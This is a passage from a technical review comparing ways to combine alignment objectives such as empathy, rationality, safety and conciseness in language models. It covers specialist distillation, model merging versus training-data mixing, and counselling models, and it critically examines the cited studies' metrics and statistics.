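Δ_k(v) = log π_k(v) − log π_student(v) − (the student's average of this difference)

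Let Δ_low be the correction from the chosen specialist and Δ_high the one from a specialist for a higher-ranked objective. If their inner product is negative, LMOPD removes the opposing part:

d = Δ_low − (Δ_low · Δ_high / ‖Δ_high‖²) Δ_high

The student then learns from a target proportional to π_student(v) · exp(d(v)). LMOPD applies the PCGrad projection to predicted probabilities instead of parameter gradients, and adjusts only the lower-ranked specialist's contribution. It repeats the projection for each higher-ranked specialist.

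Take the three words from the exam example, with a student that gives each a probability of one third. Suppose empathy ranks first, and the reply passed on empathy but failed on rationality. In the order "devastating", "painful", "weak", the corrections are

Δ_E = (1.51, 1.08, −2.59) and Δ_R = (−2.59, 1.08, 1.51)

Their inner product is −6.64 and ‖Δ_E‖² is 10.12, so LMOPD adds 0.66 times Δ_E to Δ_R. The result is (−1.60, 1.78, −0.19), which gives these targets:

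| Target | devastating | painful | weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality specialist | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| After projection | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The projection moves most of the probability to the word that both specialists support. Jang and colleagues also multiply the chosen specialist's correction by 0.9, which changes these numbers slightly. But the inner product counts every word in the vocabulary equally, so words with almost no chance of appearing can affect the result as much as likely ones. With several higher-ranked specialists, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

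If two corrections are exact opposites, the projection leaves nothing to learn. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026), which uses a similar projection on gradients, therefore limits how much the projection can shrink the update. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the student follows the chosen teacher on a disputed token only if the change does not noticeably go against any other teacher. With the three words above, the student would raise "painful" and leave the other two alone.

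### LMOPD with two experts

Jang and colleagues tested LMOPD on a model with about 30 billion parameters, an internal predecessor of Cohere's North Mini Code, and trained it on private mathematics data. They ranked correctness first, then reasoning quality, which a judge model scored, and then conciseness. One "capability expert" taught both correctness and reasoning quality, and another taught conciseness. For evaluation, they used problems from three mathematics competitions and sampled 50 answers per problem.

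The main measure is retained gain, which is negative when the merged model is worse than the base model and above 100% when the merged model beats the specialist.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, equal weights | 61.2% | 61.6% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Soup, capability expert weighted 2:1 | 72.7% | 84.3% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| GDPO, equal weights | −457.9% | −154.4% | 355.8% | −85.5% |
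| GDPO, correctness weighted 25:1:1 | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% | 18.9% |
| Joint training, other rewards only if correct | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| LMOPD | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% | 84.4% |
| Capability expert alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2% | 79.7% |

Equal-weight GDPO cut accuracy from 0.711 to 0.559 and average answer length from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. This result is weak evidence about joint training in general, because GDPO could earn the conciseness reward with short wrong answers, while the conciseness expert earned a reward only when its answer was correct. The joint run that also required a correct answer for the conciseness reward is the fairer comparison, and it retained 70% of the accuracy gain.

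Retained gain can make small differences look large. The capability expert raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, so LMOPD's 30-point lead over the better soup in retained gain is only one percentage point in accuracy, 74.5% against 73.5%. The standard errors on the two retained gains are 15.5 and 14.0 points. Both gains are calculated from the same base and specialist scores, so they share much of this error and the comparison is more certain than it appears. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, but Jang and colleagues trained LMOPD three times, and the runs retained 89%, 103% and 120% of the accuracy gain. All three are above the soup, so the lead in accuracy is fairly credible.

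The evidence that LMOPD combined two specialists is much weaker. The capability expert had already become more concise without any merging, and LMOPD added only 7.7 points to its score of 39.2%. Under the score's length formula, that gain corresponds to cutting an 11,300-token answer by about 200 tokens, while the conciseness expert's score corresponds to a cut of about 1,500.

The student had little chance to learn more, because only 0.6% of replies, about 120 out of 20,480, carried a constraint from a higher-ranked expert. With two experts, these are the only replies that the conciseness expert taught, so LMOPD's result is close to ordinary distillation from one teacher. There may have been so few because the judge's instructions reserve a perfect reasoning score for rare solutions. A gate that required a perfect score would send nearly every correct answer to the capability expert.

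Projection also had little effect on the corrections in this test, shortening them by only 0.1% on average. Yet the run without it retained 95.3% of the accuracy gain, compared with 102.9% for the run with it. Runs with nearly identical training can therefore differ by several percentage points.

### LMOPD with four experts

The second test ranked five objectives: correct answers, correct reasoning steps, verification (whether the solution checks its answer), efficiency (whether it avoids dead ends) and conciseness. One expert taught the first two, and each of the other three had its own expert.

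| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, equal weights | 31.4% | 51.6% | −2.3% | 28.7% | 40.2% | 29.9% |
| Joint training, other rewards only if correct | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% | 34.4% |
| LMOPD, random teacher | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 6.8% |
| LMOPD without projection | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% | 29.8% |
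| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning-correctness expert alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% | 42.4% |
| Verification expert alone | 79.7% | 124.4% | 100% | −58.5% | −44.3% | 40.3% |

LMOPD did much better than the soup and the joint run on the two objectives it ranked highest, but fell slightly below the base model on verification and efficiency. Jang and colleagues accept these losses as a consequence of the ranking. They also acknowledge that strict routing can leave the later experts with too few replies to teach on, since each expert receives only replies that pass every earlier check. The three lower-ranked experts received just 13.7% of replies.

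By the same ranking, though, a developer would do at least as well without merging. The reasoning-correctness expert alone has a higher mean than LMOPD and scores higher on the first three objectives but lower on the last two. The verification expert is an even better alternative if the ranking tolerates small differences. Its accuracy was 74.3% against LMOPD's 74.8%, a difference within the standard errors, and it scored higher on reasoning correctness and far higher on verification.

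The 124.4% also shows that the scale is applied inconsistently. Jang and colleagues define 100% as the best available specialist's score, but for reasoning correctness they use the expert trained for it, although the verification expert scored higher. Measured against the verification expert, LMOPD retained 71% of the gain in reasoning correctness instead of 89%. The 100% mark for conciseness rose between the two tests because the efficiency expert wrote shorter answers than the conciseness expert. LMOPD's retained gain fell from 46.9% to 28.0% as a result, even though its conciseness score rose slightly, from 0.798 to 0.800.

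Choosing teachers at random did badly, which Jang and colleagues take as evidence for choosing each reply's teacher according to the reply's first failure. But random choice presumably gave the efficiency expert about a quarter of the replies, and that expert is much less accurate than the base model. A better control would keep each teacher's share of replies the same and shuffle only which replies it gets.

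Projection looks more useful with four experts, where it raised the retained share of the accuracy gain from 54.0% to 90.6%. This is a difference of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, based on one run of each version. The three runs with two experts had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the improvement is plausible but needs repeating. Jang and colleagues tested only mathematics, and nobody outside Cohere can repeat the exact experiment because the starting model and training data are private.

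### Whether a ranking suits empathy and rationality

Empathy and rationality have no obvious order of priority, unlike correctness and conciseness in mathematics, where a wrong answer makes conciseness nearly worthless. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems about five qualities of a therapist (*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, 2026). Empathy was the top priority for 62.7%, but the average importance of the five qualities ranged only from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. Most people may put empathy first but be unwilling to give up much of any other quality for it. The survey did not cover rationality, although it included support for the patient's own efforts to change.

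LMOPD's graded gates would also push the student away from balance in the exam example. Suppose empathy ranks first. An analytical reply scores below average on empathy, so the empathy specialist pushes the student towards comforting replies. As these become common, the average rises above the mixed reply's 0.6, and the mixed reply fails on empathy too. A comforting reply can still fail on rationality, but once it has begun with "You", the only other way to continue is with analysis. The two specialists' corrections are then exact opposites, and projection removes all of the rationality specialist's correction. The student ends up close to the empathy specialist that the developer started with.

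A fixed minimum score for each attribute would avoid this. With a minimum of 0.5, the mixed reply would pass both checks and LMOPD would leave it alone. A developer could also rank a yes-or-no check first, such as whether the reply endorses the person's false conclusion, because warmth does not make up for that mistake. The student would still have to learn to write mixed replies, which neither one-sided specialist does often. To learn this, it would need specialists trained partly on both attributes, or a reward for the whole reply, like SMOPD's anchor.

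## Merging specialists compared with mixing their training data

Developers who have separate data for each attribute can pool it and train one policy on all of it. Researchers call this form of joint training data mixing. The earlier comparisons of joint training with merging gave conflicting results. Joint training did better than plain averaging in experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, but worse than task arithmetic in those by Gao and colleagues.

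### When mixing and merging give the same model

Let g_E and g_R be the gradients of the losses on the empathy data and the rationality data at the shared starting point. With equal weights and learning rate η, a mixed-data run takes a step of −η(g_E + g_R)/2. If each specialist takes one step on its own data with the same learning rate, the average of their parameters moves by the same amount. The total compute is the same if each specialist processes its half of the mixed batch.

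From the second step on, the gradients come from different parameters. After two steps, to second order in η, the models differ by

average of specialists − mixed-data policy = (η²/4) · (H_E − H_R)(g_E − g_R)

H_E and H_R are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each loss curves. The difference is zero if the two losses have the same curvature. In the earlier example where averaging did worse than the base model, the curvatures were very different, and by the formula the average lies 8η² beyond the mixed-data policy on both parameters.

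The choice between merging and mixing therefore matters less when updates are small. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) cites several studies in which merging was a good substitute for training on the mixture, as long as the updates stayed small. *MergeMix* (2026) uses merging this way to choose data proportions for an intermediate stage of training. It trains four specialists on 5 billion tokens each, merges them in many ratios, and uses the best ratio as a guide to the best mixture. This requires 20 billion training tokens, while testing ten mixtures directly at 200 billion tokens each would require 2 trillion.

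### General ability and safety in six languages

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging specialists with mixing their training data on Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that had not been optimised for safety. They trained one specialist on general prompts, another on safety prompts, and a third model on a mixture with about 15% safety data. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example replies, and once with DPO.

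They merged the specialists using weighted averaging (linear merging), SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. SLERP moves along an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line, so the result does not shrink when the sets point in different directions. DARE-TIES randomly drops some changes and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

GPT-4 judged the replies in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The table shows the reduction in harmful replies relative to Aya 23, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to Aya 23's on general prompts.

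| Model | Harm reduction, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General specialist | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Safety specialist | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Mixed data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

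The abstract reports gains over mixing of up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety. These gains come from two different merged models, each of which did worse than the mixture on the other measure. Three of the eight merges beat the mixture on both measures: SLERP with either kind of training, and DARE-TIES with DPO. SLERP's advantage varied by language. With DPO, it reduced harm more than the mixture did in four languages but less in Spanish and in English, where it reduced harm by 56.1%, compared with 68.8% for the mixture.

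The mixture was a weak baseline. With DPO, the safety specialist beat it on both measures, so the proportion of safety data was probably poorly chosen, and a higher one might have done better. The safety specialist also reduced harm by 10 points more than the SLERP merge did, with a win rate only 3 points lower.

Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of six languages on mixed safety and general data, then merged the models with TIES. The merged model outperformed a single multilingual model by up to 6.6% on safety and 3.8% on general performance. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better still. They attribute the difference to interference between languages in the larger merge.

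### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested mixing more rigorously in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten preference datasets. For merging, they sorted the datasets into five groups by attribute and trained a specialist on each group. For mixing, they tried hand-chosen proportions, selection by a reward model, and Hummer, which filters out data that conflicts with the rest.

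They compared these with twelve existing merging methods and their own, RESM. RESM builds on an earlier method, TSVM, and works on each layer's updates as follows:

1. It splits each specialist's update into simple patterns ordered by size, using singular value decomposition, and adjusts the patterns so that different specialists' patterns overlap less.
2. It weights each specialist by its share of the unusually large parameter changes, meaning those more than three standard deviations above the average for their row.
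3. It keeps more patterns in layers where most changes are tiny, then adds the remaining patterns to the base model.

In the table, "safe replies" comes from Salad-Bench, a safety test, and "harmless requests answered" comes from OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. The overall gain averages the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness is the average of the two safety columns. All columns except the last are for Llama.

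| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies | Harmless requests answered | Overall gain | Overall gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Helpful and harmless specialist | 59.3 | 54.5 | 90.3 | 58.9 | 9.7% | −2.4% |
| Best mixture (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
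| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.4% |

On each model, only three of the twelve existing merging methods beat the best data mixture, and only TSVM did so on both models. On Llama, TIES gained just 0.5%.

RESM's lead over Hummer on Llama depends mainly on its score for avoiding needless refusals. The original model answered only 27% of harmless requests that looked risky, so any improvement is large in relative terms. RESM gave slightly fewer safe replies than the original model, while Hummer gave more. If harmlessness were scored only on safe replies, RESM's overall gain would be 2.9% and Hummer's 2.5%. RESM's remaining lead would come from honesty, where the gap is 13 answers out of 500. The Mistral result is more convincing because RESM beat Hummer on both safety tests and on helpfulness, and was only about three answers behind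 on honesty.

Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Their finding that honesty training weakens harmlessness depends partly on how harmlessness is scored. Honesty training raised the share of safe replies from both models but also made them refuse more harmless requests, and the combined harmlessness score fell.

### A 2026 comparison on code

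Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for writing and summarising code in *Multi-task Code LLMs*. They fine-tuned two families of coding models at two sizes, using the same settings for the specialists and a model trained on the pooled data. Because every run made two passes through its data, the two specialists together processed as much data as the mixed run. The table shows the average change from the specialists' scores.

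| Model | Mixed data | Best of four merges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | −1.26% | −7.11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | −1.89% | −2.75% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −2.57% | −2.08% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | −0.17% | −0.01% |

Zhu and colleagues recommend mixing for small models and merging for larger ones. The evidence for mixing small models is fairly strong, at least for Qwen, but merging's lead at 7 billion parameters is tiny and depends on choosing the merging method after seeing the results. DELLA, which drops changes at random but takes their size into account, was best on Qwen, and DARE was best on DeepSeek, but each did worse than mixing on the other model. Any single merging method lost at least 2.2% on average across the two larger models, compared with 1.4% for mixing. The abstract also reports a score of 92.7% on the HumanEval coding test for a merged Qwen model, above the specialist's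 90.9%, but the best merged score in the main results table is 90.2%.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation for the effect of size is also doubtful. The two specialists' updates were more strongly correlated in the small models, which they take as a sign of interference. But two identical updates have a correlation of 1, and averaging them loses nothing. Correlation and merging losses may both depend on size for some other reason.

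### Behaviour outside every specialist's training

A base model may have learned to direct a suicidal user to emergency help. If neither the empathy data nor the rationality data contains such conversations, training does nothing to protect that behaviour, and tests of the two attributes would not reveal its loss.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied how an unsafe parent model affects a merged model and found that several popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. To fix this, they first generate synthetic safety data and data for each domain. They report that using alignment data during the merge produced models that were both expert and aligned.

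The problem has grown as merging has become more common. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), public hubs now hold tens of thousands of merged models, and later studies found that harmful replies rose sharply in the worst cases.

Merging can weaken safety in two ways. If the shared base model is already safe, the specialists' updates may disrupt its safe behaviour. If the base is not safe and only one specialist has had safety training, averaging shrinks that specialist's update. The experiments on Aya 23 are closer to the second case. With DPO, SLERP kept 85% of the safety specialist's reduction in harm and linear merging kept 71%.

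When the base model is already safe, one way to preserve its safety is to limit how much fine-tuning changes it. *When Skills Meet Safety* describes SafeMERGE as selectively merging safety-aligned layers. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, and reports less loss of safety and better performance on the new task without extra safety data. Another approach is to add safety back. MergeAlign, from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, combines a domain specialist's update with an alignment update. On Llama 3 models for medicine and finance, this greatly improved alignment with little or no loss of domain knowledge.

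The merged model can also be trained further, though this can reduce general ability. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged the SFT models with SLERP and then ran DPO on the result, harm fell by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when they ran DPO before merging. But the win rate dropped from 78% to 74%.

These repairs have limits. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that strong corrections can make a model less fluent, while weak ones may leave it unsafe. Someone could also make a model less safe by subtracting an alignment update, as with negative weights in multi-objective decoding. Ordinary safety tests may miss some of the damage. *AlignMerge* (2025) found replies from merged models that stayed below the toxicity level for refusal, even though measurements of the models' internal representations showed drift away from the safety specialist.

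*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging an instruction-trained model with its public base model adds no new risk, because the merged model is at least as safe as the base model. As the base model's share of the merge increased, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. These results fit the claim but do not prove it for other behaviours, and a test of knowledge does not measure willingness to help with harm. Users who switched from the instruction-trained model to the merged one would still lose some protection.

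None of this shows that mixing is safer. Fine-tuning on a pool without safety data can also damage safety, and the medical and financial specialists that MergeAlign repaired had become less safe through fine-tuning alone. But training on general data can improve safety. On Aya 23, the general specialist produced about 40% fewer harmful replies than the base model.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

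Merging usually gets more tuning, because a new merge takes almost no compute and a new mixture needs another training run. Aakanksha and colleagues searched five values for the merging weights and tried four methods, but used only one real mixture. Yang and colleagues compared thirteen merging methods with three kinds of mixture, and Zhu and colleagues compared four methods with one mixture. Reporting the best of many attempts inflates the result. If twelve methods were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 1.6 points too high on average, compared with about 0.8 points for the best of three. The real bias is probably smaller, since merges of the same specialists share much of their error.

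A fair comparison also needs a strong joint baseline. In the mathematics comparison by Jang and colleagues, merging looked far better than joint training until the joint run rewarded conciseness only for correct answers.

Researchers should count the compute for every trial, including discarded ones. Yang and colleagues tried up to eight combinations of β and learning rate for their specialists and kept the best, but they don't describe a similar search for the mixtures. Aakanksha and colleagues don't report total compute.

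None of the three studies reports repeated training runs with different random seeds. Yang and colleagues varied the seed only in the merging step, which does not measure variation between specialists trained with different seeds. Differences of a few tenths of a point, like those between the larger coding models, could easily disappear in a second training run.

The judge model may also favour the same kinds of responses as the training data. GPT-4-Turbo labelled most of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, and GPT-4 scored honesty and part of helpfulness. Aakanksha and colleagues used GPT-4 for both measures, and took their safety test from the dataset they had used to generate the safety training data. Mixing and merging both benefit from this, but the method whose outputs are closer to what the judge favours benefits more. The coding study is less affected because it scored programs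 by running them and summaries by their overlap with reference texts.

Averaging several models trained on the same data can also improve accuracy, so a merge can gain from averaging even without specialisation. On Aya 23, the linear merge of the SFT models had a win rate of 76.0%, higher than either parent model. Some of that improvement may have come from averaging two training runs, which the single mixed-data run could not benefit from.

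### An experiment to settle the question

To find out whether specialists are worth training for attributes such as empathy and rationality, researchers could run the following experiment at several model sizes:

1. Start every run from the same base model and use the same pool of examples for mixing and for merging.
2. Give mixing and merging equal total compute, including tuning and evaluation. Spend it on data proportions and training settings for mixing, and on training settings, merging methods and coefficients for merging.
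3. Make every choice on validation prompts, then test once on new prompts.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning, with at least five seeds. If scores vary between runs by 0.5 points, as accuracy did in the repeated runs by Jang and colleagues, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points.
5. Include each specialist alone, and the average of two mixed-data models trained with the same total compute.
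6. Ask people who did not label the training data to score both attributes on each reply, without knowing which model wrote it. Separately test safety, needless refusals and factual accuracy.

Merging specialists would be better than mixing their training data if it improved the Pareto front by more than the variation between seeds, with no greater loss on the separate tests. If averaging two mixed-data models worked as well as merging specialists, the benefit would come from averaging, and the developer could pool the data instead of training specialists.

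## What counselling models show

The comparisons of merging with data mixing covered general chat, safety and code. Beikzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison on replies to people seeking mental health help. Their merged model did worse than both jointly trained models on empathy and safety.

### Merging an empathy specialist with a safety specialist

The study began with the survey of 335 people, all of whom had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. The respondents were 124 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 people who joined through the recruitment platform Prolific. Most put empathy first. Beikzadeh and colleagues turned 150 of the responses into patient profiles, which listed each person's diagnoses, attitudes to AI and preferences in therapy. GPT-5 played these patients, 100 to label training data and the other 50 to judge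 the finished models. The researchers added safety, which was not among the qualities in the survey, because they regard it as a requirement whatever patients prefer.

The prompts were posts from mental health forums on Reddit, 2,379 for training and 600 for testing. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote five replies to each training post, and 50 simulated patients ranked them on each attribute. The best and worst replies became the preference pair for that attribute. Starting from the same Mistral model, Beikzadeh and colleagues trained five policies:

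- an empathy specialist, using DPO on the empathy pairs alone
- a MODPO policy, which learned from the empathy pairs with a safety reward model supplying the margin, at equal weights
- a joint-loss DPO policy, whose loss adds the log-ratio differences from an empathy pair and a safety pair before applying the sigmoid
- a merged policy, which combines the parameters of the empathy specialist and a separate safety specialist, as in Personalized Soups
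- a supervised policy, which learned to imitate the preferred empathetic replies

They also tested GPT-4o and the original Mistral model. For each test post and each pair of models, the 50 simulated test patients voted for the better reply. A model's win rate is the share of posts it won, averaged over its six opponents.

| Policy | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy specialist | 93.6% | 47.8% |
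| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merged specialists | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised on empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Both jointly trained policies dominated the merged one. Compared with the empathy specialist, MODPO gained 14.8 points on safety and lost 16.0 on empathy, while the merged policy gained 10.6 on safety and lost 41.1 on empathy.

Beikzadeh and colleagues report only one merged policy and do not state its merging coefficients. Giving the empathy specialist more weight would probably have raised empathy and lowered safety. If the win rates changed linearly between the merged policy and the empathy specialist, a merge that matched MODPO on empathy would have a safety win rate of about 52%, more than 10 points below MODPO's. The actual safety win rate could be higher than this linear estimate, so a search over coefficients might have narrowed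 the gap.

The results omit the safety specialist, so readers can't calculate how much of its gain the merged policy retained. If the specialist was weak, the merged policy started at a disadvantage unrelated to merging.

### How far the win rates can be trusted

A win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. On empathy, the merged policy lost to the three other DPO policies, so most of its 52.5% win rate came from beating the supervised policy, GPT-4o and the original Mistral model. Adding more weak models would have raised that rate without changing any of its replies.

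Majority voting also makes small differences look large. If each of the 50 simulated patients independently had a 60% chance of preferring one reply, a majority would prefer it about 90% of the time. The votes are not independent, however, because GPT-5 plays every patient. GPT-5 also labelled the training data, so the evaluation favours policies that learned to match its labels.

The study measured safety, not rationality. Its definition of safety covers preventing harm, recognising a crisis and staying within the limits of one's competence. A reply urging the student who failed an exam to see a counsellor could do well on all three without questioning the belief that failing makes them worthless. Safety and rationality do overlap somewhat, since Beikzadeh and colleagues list reinforcing false beliefs among the risks of using language models as counsellors.

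Six licensed clinicians also compared pairs of replies to 100 of the test posts, one from the original Mistral model and one from a later MODPO policy trained on safety and all five qualities from the survey. They did not evaluate the merged policy. The majority preferred the MODPO policy on every criterion, but the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference.

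Beikzadeh and colleagues report that GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference in 70.3% of the posts without a tie, slightly more often than individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues. But GPT-5 chose the MODPO policy on all of those posts, so always choosing MODPO would have matched the majority just as often. The reported counts imply that the clinicians preferred the original model on about 27 of the 100 posts. GPT-5's judgments therefore seem to exaggerate how much better the trained policy is, and they may also exaggerate the differences between MODPO and merging.

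Joint training also became less effective at improving safety as the number of objectives grew. The MODPO policy trained on empathy and safety beat the original model on safety in 69.8% of posts and lost in 29.7%. Policies trained on safety and four or five other criteria no longer had a statistically significant advantage over the original model on safety. Beikzadeh and colleagues did not merge six specialists, so their results cannot show whether merging or joint training works better with more objectives.

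### EMORL: combining hidden states

In *EMORL*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three specialists for a narrower counselling task, in which the model writes a single reply that reflects a client's problem back to them. One specialist learned to reflect what the client had said, another to show empathy and the third to write fluently. Each was a low-rank adapter on T5-base, which has only 220 million parameters. Two text classifiers supplied the rewards for reflection and empathy. The fluency reward was higher for text that was more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model.

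EMORL runs all three specialists at every step and adds up their last hidden states, the internal representations from which a model computes its logits:

h = αh_R + βh_E + γh_F

The subscripts stand for reflection, empathy and fluency, and each coefficient ranges from 0 to 1. The output layer W turns h into logits, and the decoder picks the token with the highest logit.

Kong and colleagues argue that hidden states carry contextual information that logits lose, and they report a much lower mean reward when they combined the specialists' outputs instead (0.59, compared with 0.79 for EMORL). But if the specialists share a linear output layer, the two methods are the same:

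W(αh_R + βh_E + γh_F) = αWh_R + βWh_E + γWh_F

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the specialists' logits, which multi-objective decoding also uses. Given the same coefficients, both methods would produce the same text. The reported difference probably comes from another part of the set-up. Kong and colleagues describe merging the specialists' predicted distributions, so they may have added probabilities instead of logits.

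They search for the coefficients in five rounds:

1. Try 0, 0.5 and 1 for each coefficient, which gives 27 combinations, and score each one by the average of the three rewards.
2. Find the block of eight neighbouring combinations with the highest total score.
3. Search inside that block with half the spacing, and repeat.

This takes 135 evaluations, compared with 32,768 for a full grid at the final spacing of 1/32. The search can miss the best combination if it lies outside the block chosen in an early round. Some evaluations are also redundant when the output layer is linear, because halving all three coefficients does not change which token has the highest logit.

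Over five repeats, the best coefficients averaged 0.94 for reflection, 0.59 for empathy and 0.09 for fluency. Giving the fluency specialist more weight made the other scores worse.

### EMORL's scores and costs

Kong and colleagues compared EMORL with two jointly trained policies, one that weighted the rewards equally and another, DynaOpt, that adjusted the weights during training. The automatic scores below are for PAIR, the counselling dataset used in training. The last column shows two mental health experts' ratings of replies from PAIR and a second dataset, averaged over the three attributes.

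| Policy | Reflection | Empathy | Fluency | Automatic mean | Expert mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base before training | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Joint training, equal weights | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| DynaOpt | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Averaged parameters | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| EMORL | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

EMORL did much better than parameter averaging, mostly on fluency, but worse than joint training. It retained about 94% of the specialists' gain in reflection, 59% in empathy and 43% in fluency, while joint training with equal weights reached 96%, 65% and 67%. These percentages are approximate because the specialists' scores come from their own training runs, while the combined policies' scores come from separate test prompts.

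The experts saw little difference between EMORL and joint training. Kong and colleagues write that EMORL came second among the trained models on all three attributes, but it came third on empathy, behind DynaOpt and the model with averaged parameters.

The experts also rated the untrained model the most fluent, at 0.69, while the trained models scored between 0.25 and 0.44. The untrained model's automatic fluency score had been well below those of EMORL and joint training, so the reward did not measure what the experts meant by fluency. In one example, a client said that stress had led to an injury and that they could no longer do the things they normally did. EMORL replied that the injury had kept the client out of the office and that they might lose their job, neither of which the client had mentioned. Kong and colleagues present this as a new perspective, but the reply invents facts about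 the client instead of reflecting what they said.

EMORL also needs more training than it first appears to. Kong and colleagues report that it used 17,529 training examples, compared with 23,398 for joint training with equal weights. Their formula counts only the longest of the three specialist runs because it assumes they all run at the same time. Together, the three runs and the search use about 29,500 examples and 10,400 seconds of processing, while joint training took about 6,000 seconds. Separate specialists could still save work if the provider later wanted a different balance, since only the search would have to run again.

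### MATE: experts that train together

*Facilitating Early Maladaptive Schema–Guided Polite and Empathetic Psychotherapeutic Support*, by Priya and Ekbal, describes MATE, a dialogue system presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. MATE has three experts, for therapy technique, politeness and empathy, which are small networks attached to one language model, Phi-3-mini. Each expert predicts which strategy a therapist would use next, such as an open question or validation. The experts do not write replies, so the empathy expert is not an empathy policy.

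The technique expert bases its prediction on the client's early maladaptive schemas, which are lasting negative beliefs about oneself or others. The student who failed an exam might show the schema called "failure to achieve". The politeness and empathy experts use the client's emotions instead. MATE then works as follows:

1. A selection policy reads the conversation and picks one of the experts.
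2. The language model writes a short prompt based on that expert and adds it to the conversation.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the language model writes the reply.

MATE first trains its experts together with the language model, then trains the whole system with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on a weighted sum of five scores, for technique, politeness, empathy, consistency with the conversation and variety. MATE is therefore joint training with a scalarised reward, even though it has separate experts. Priya and Ekbal criticise hand-chosen weights but still use this weighted sum.

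MATE did better than a fine-tuned Phi-3 model, the strongest baseline on most measures. On HOPE, a set of 212 real counselling conversations, MATE scored 0.73 for matching its technique to the client's schema, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. For matching empathy to the client's emotions, the scores were 0.68 and 0.65. Human raters saw a larger difference, giving MATE 4.35 out of 5 for technique and 4.19 for empathy, compared with 3.82 and 3.51 for the baseline. This suggests that one system can improve on technique and empathy together. The comparison provides no evidence about merging, because none of the systems combined separately trained policies.

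### Adapters for different situations

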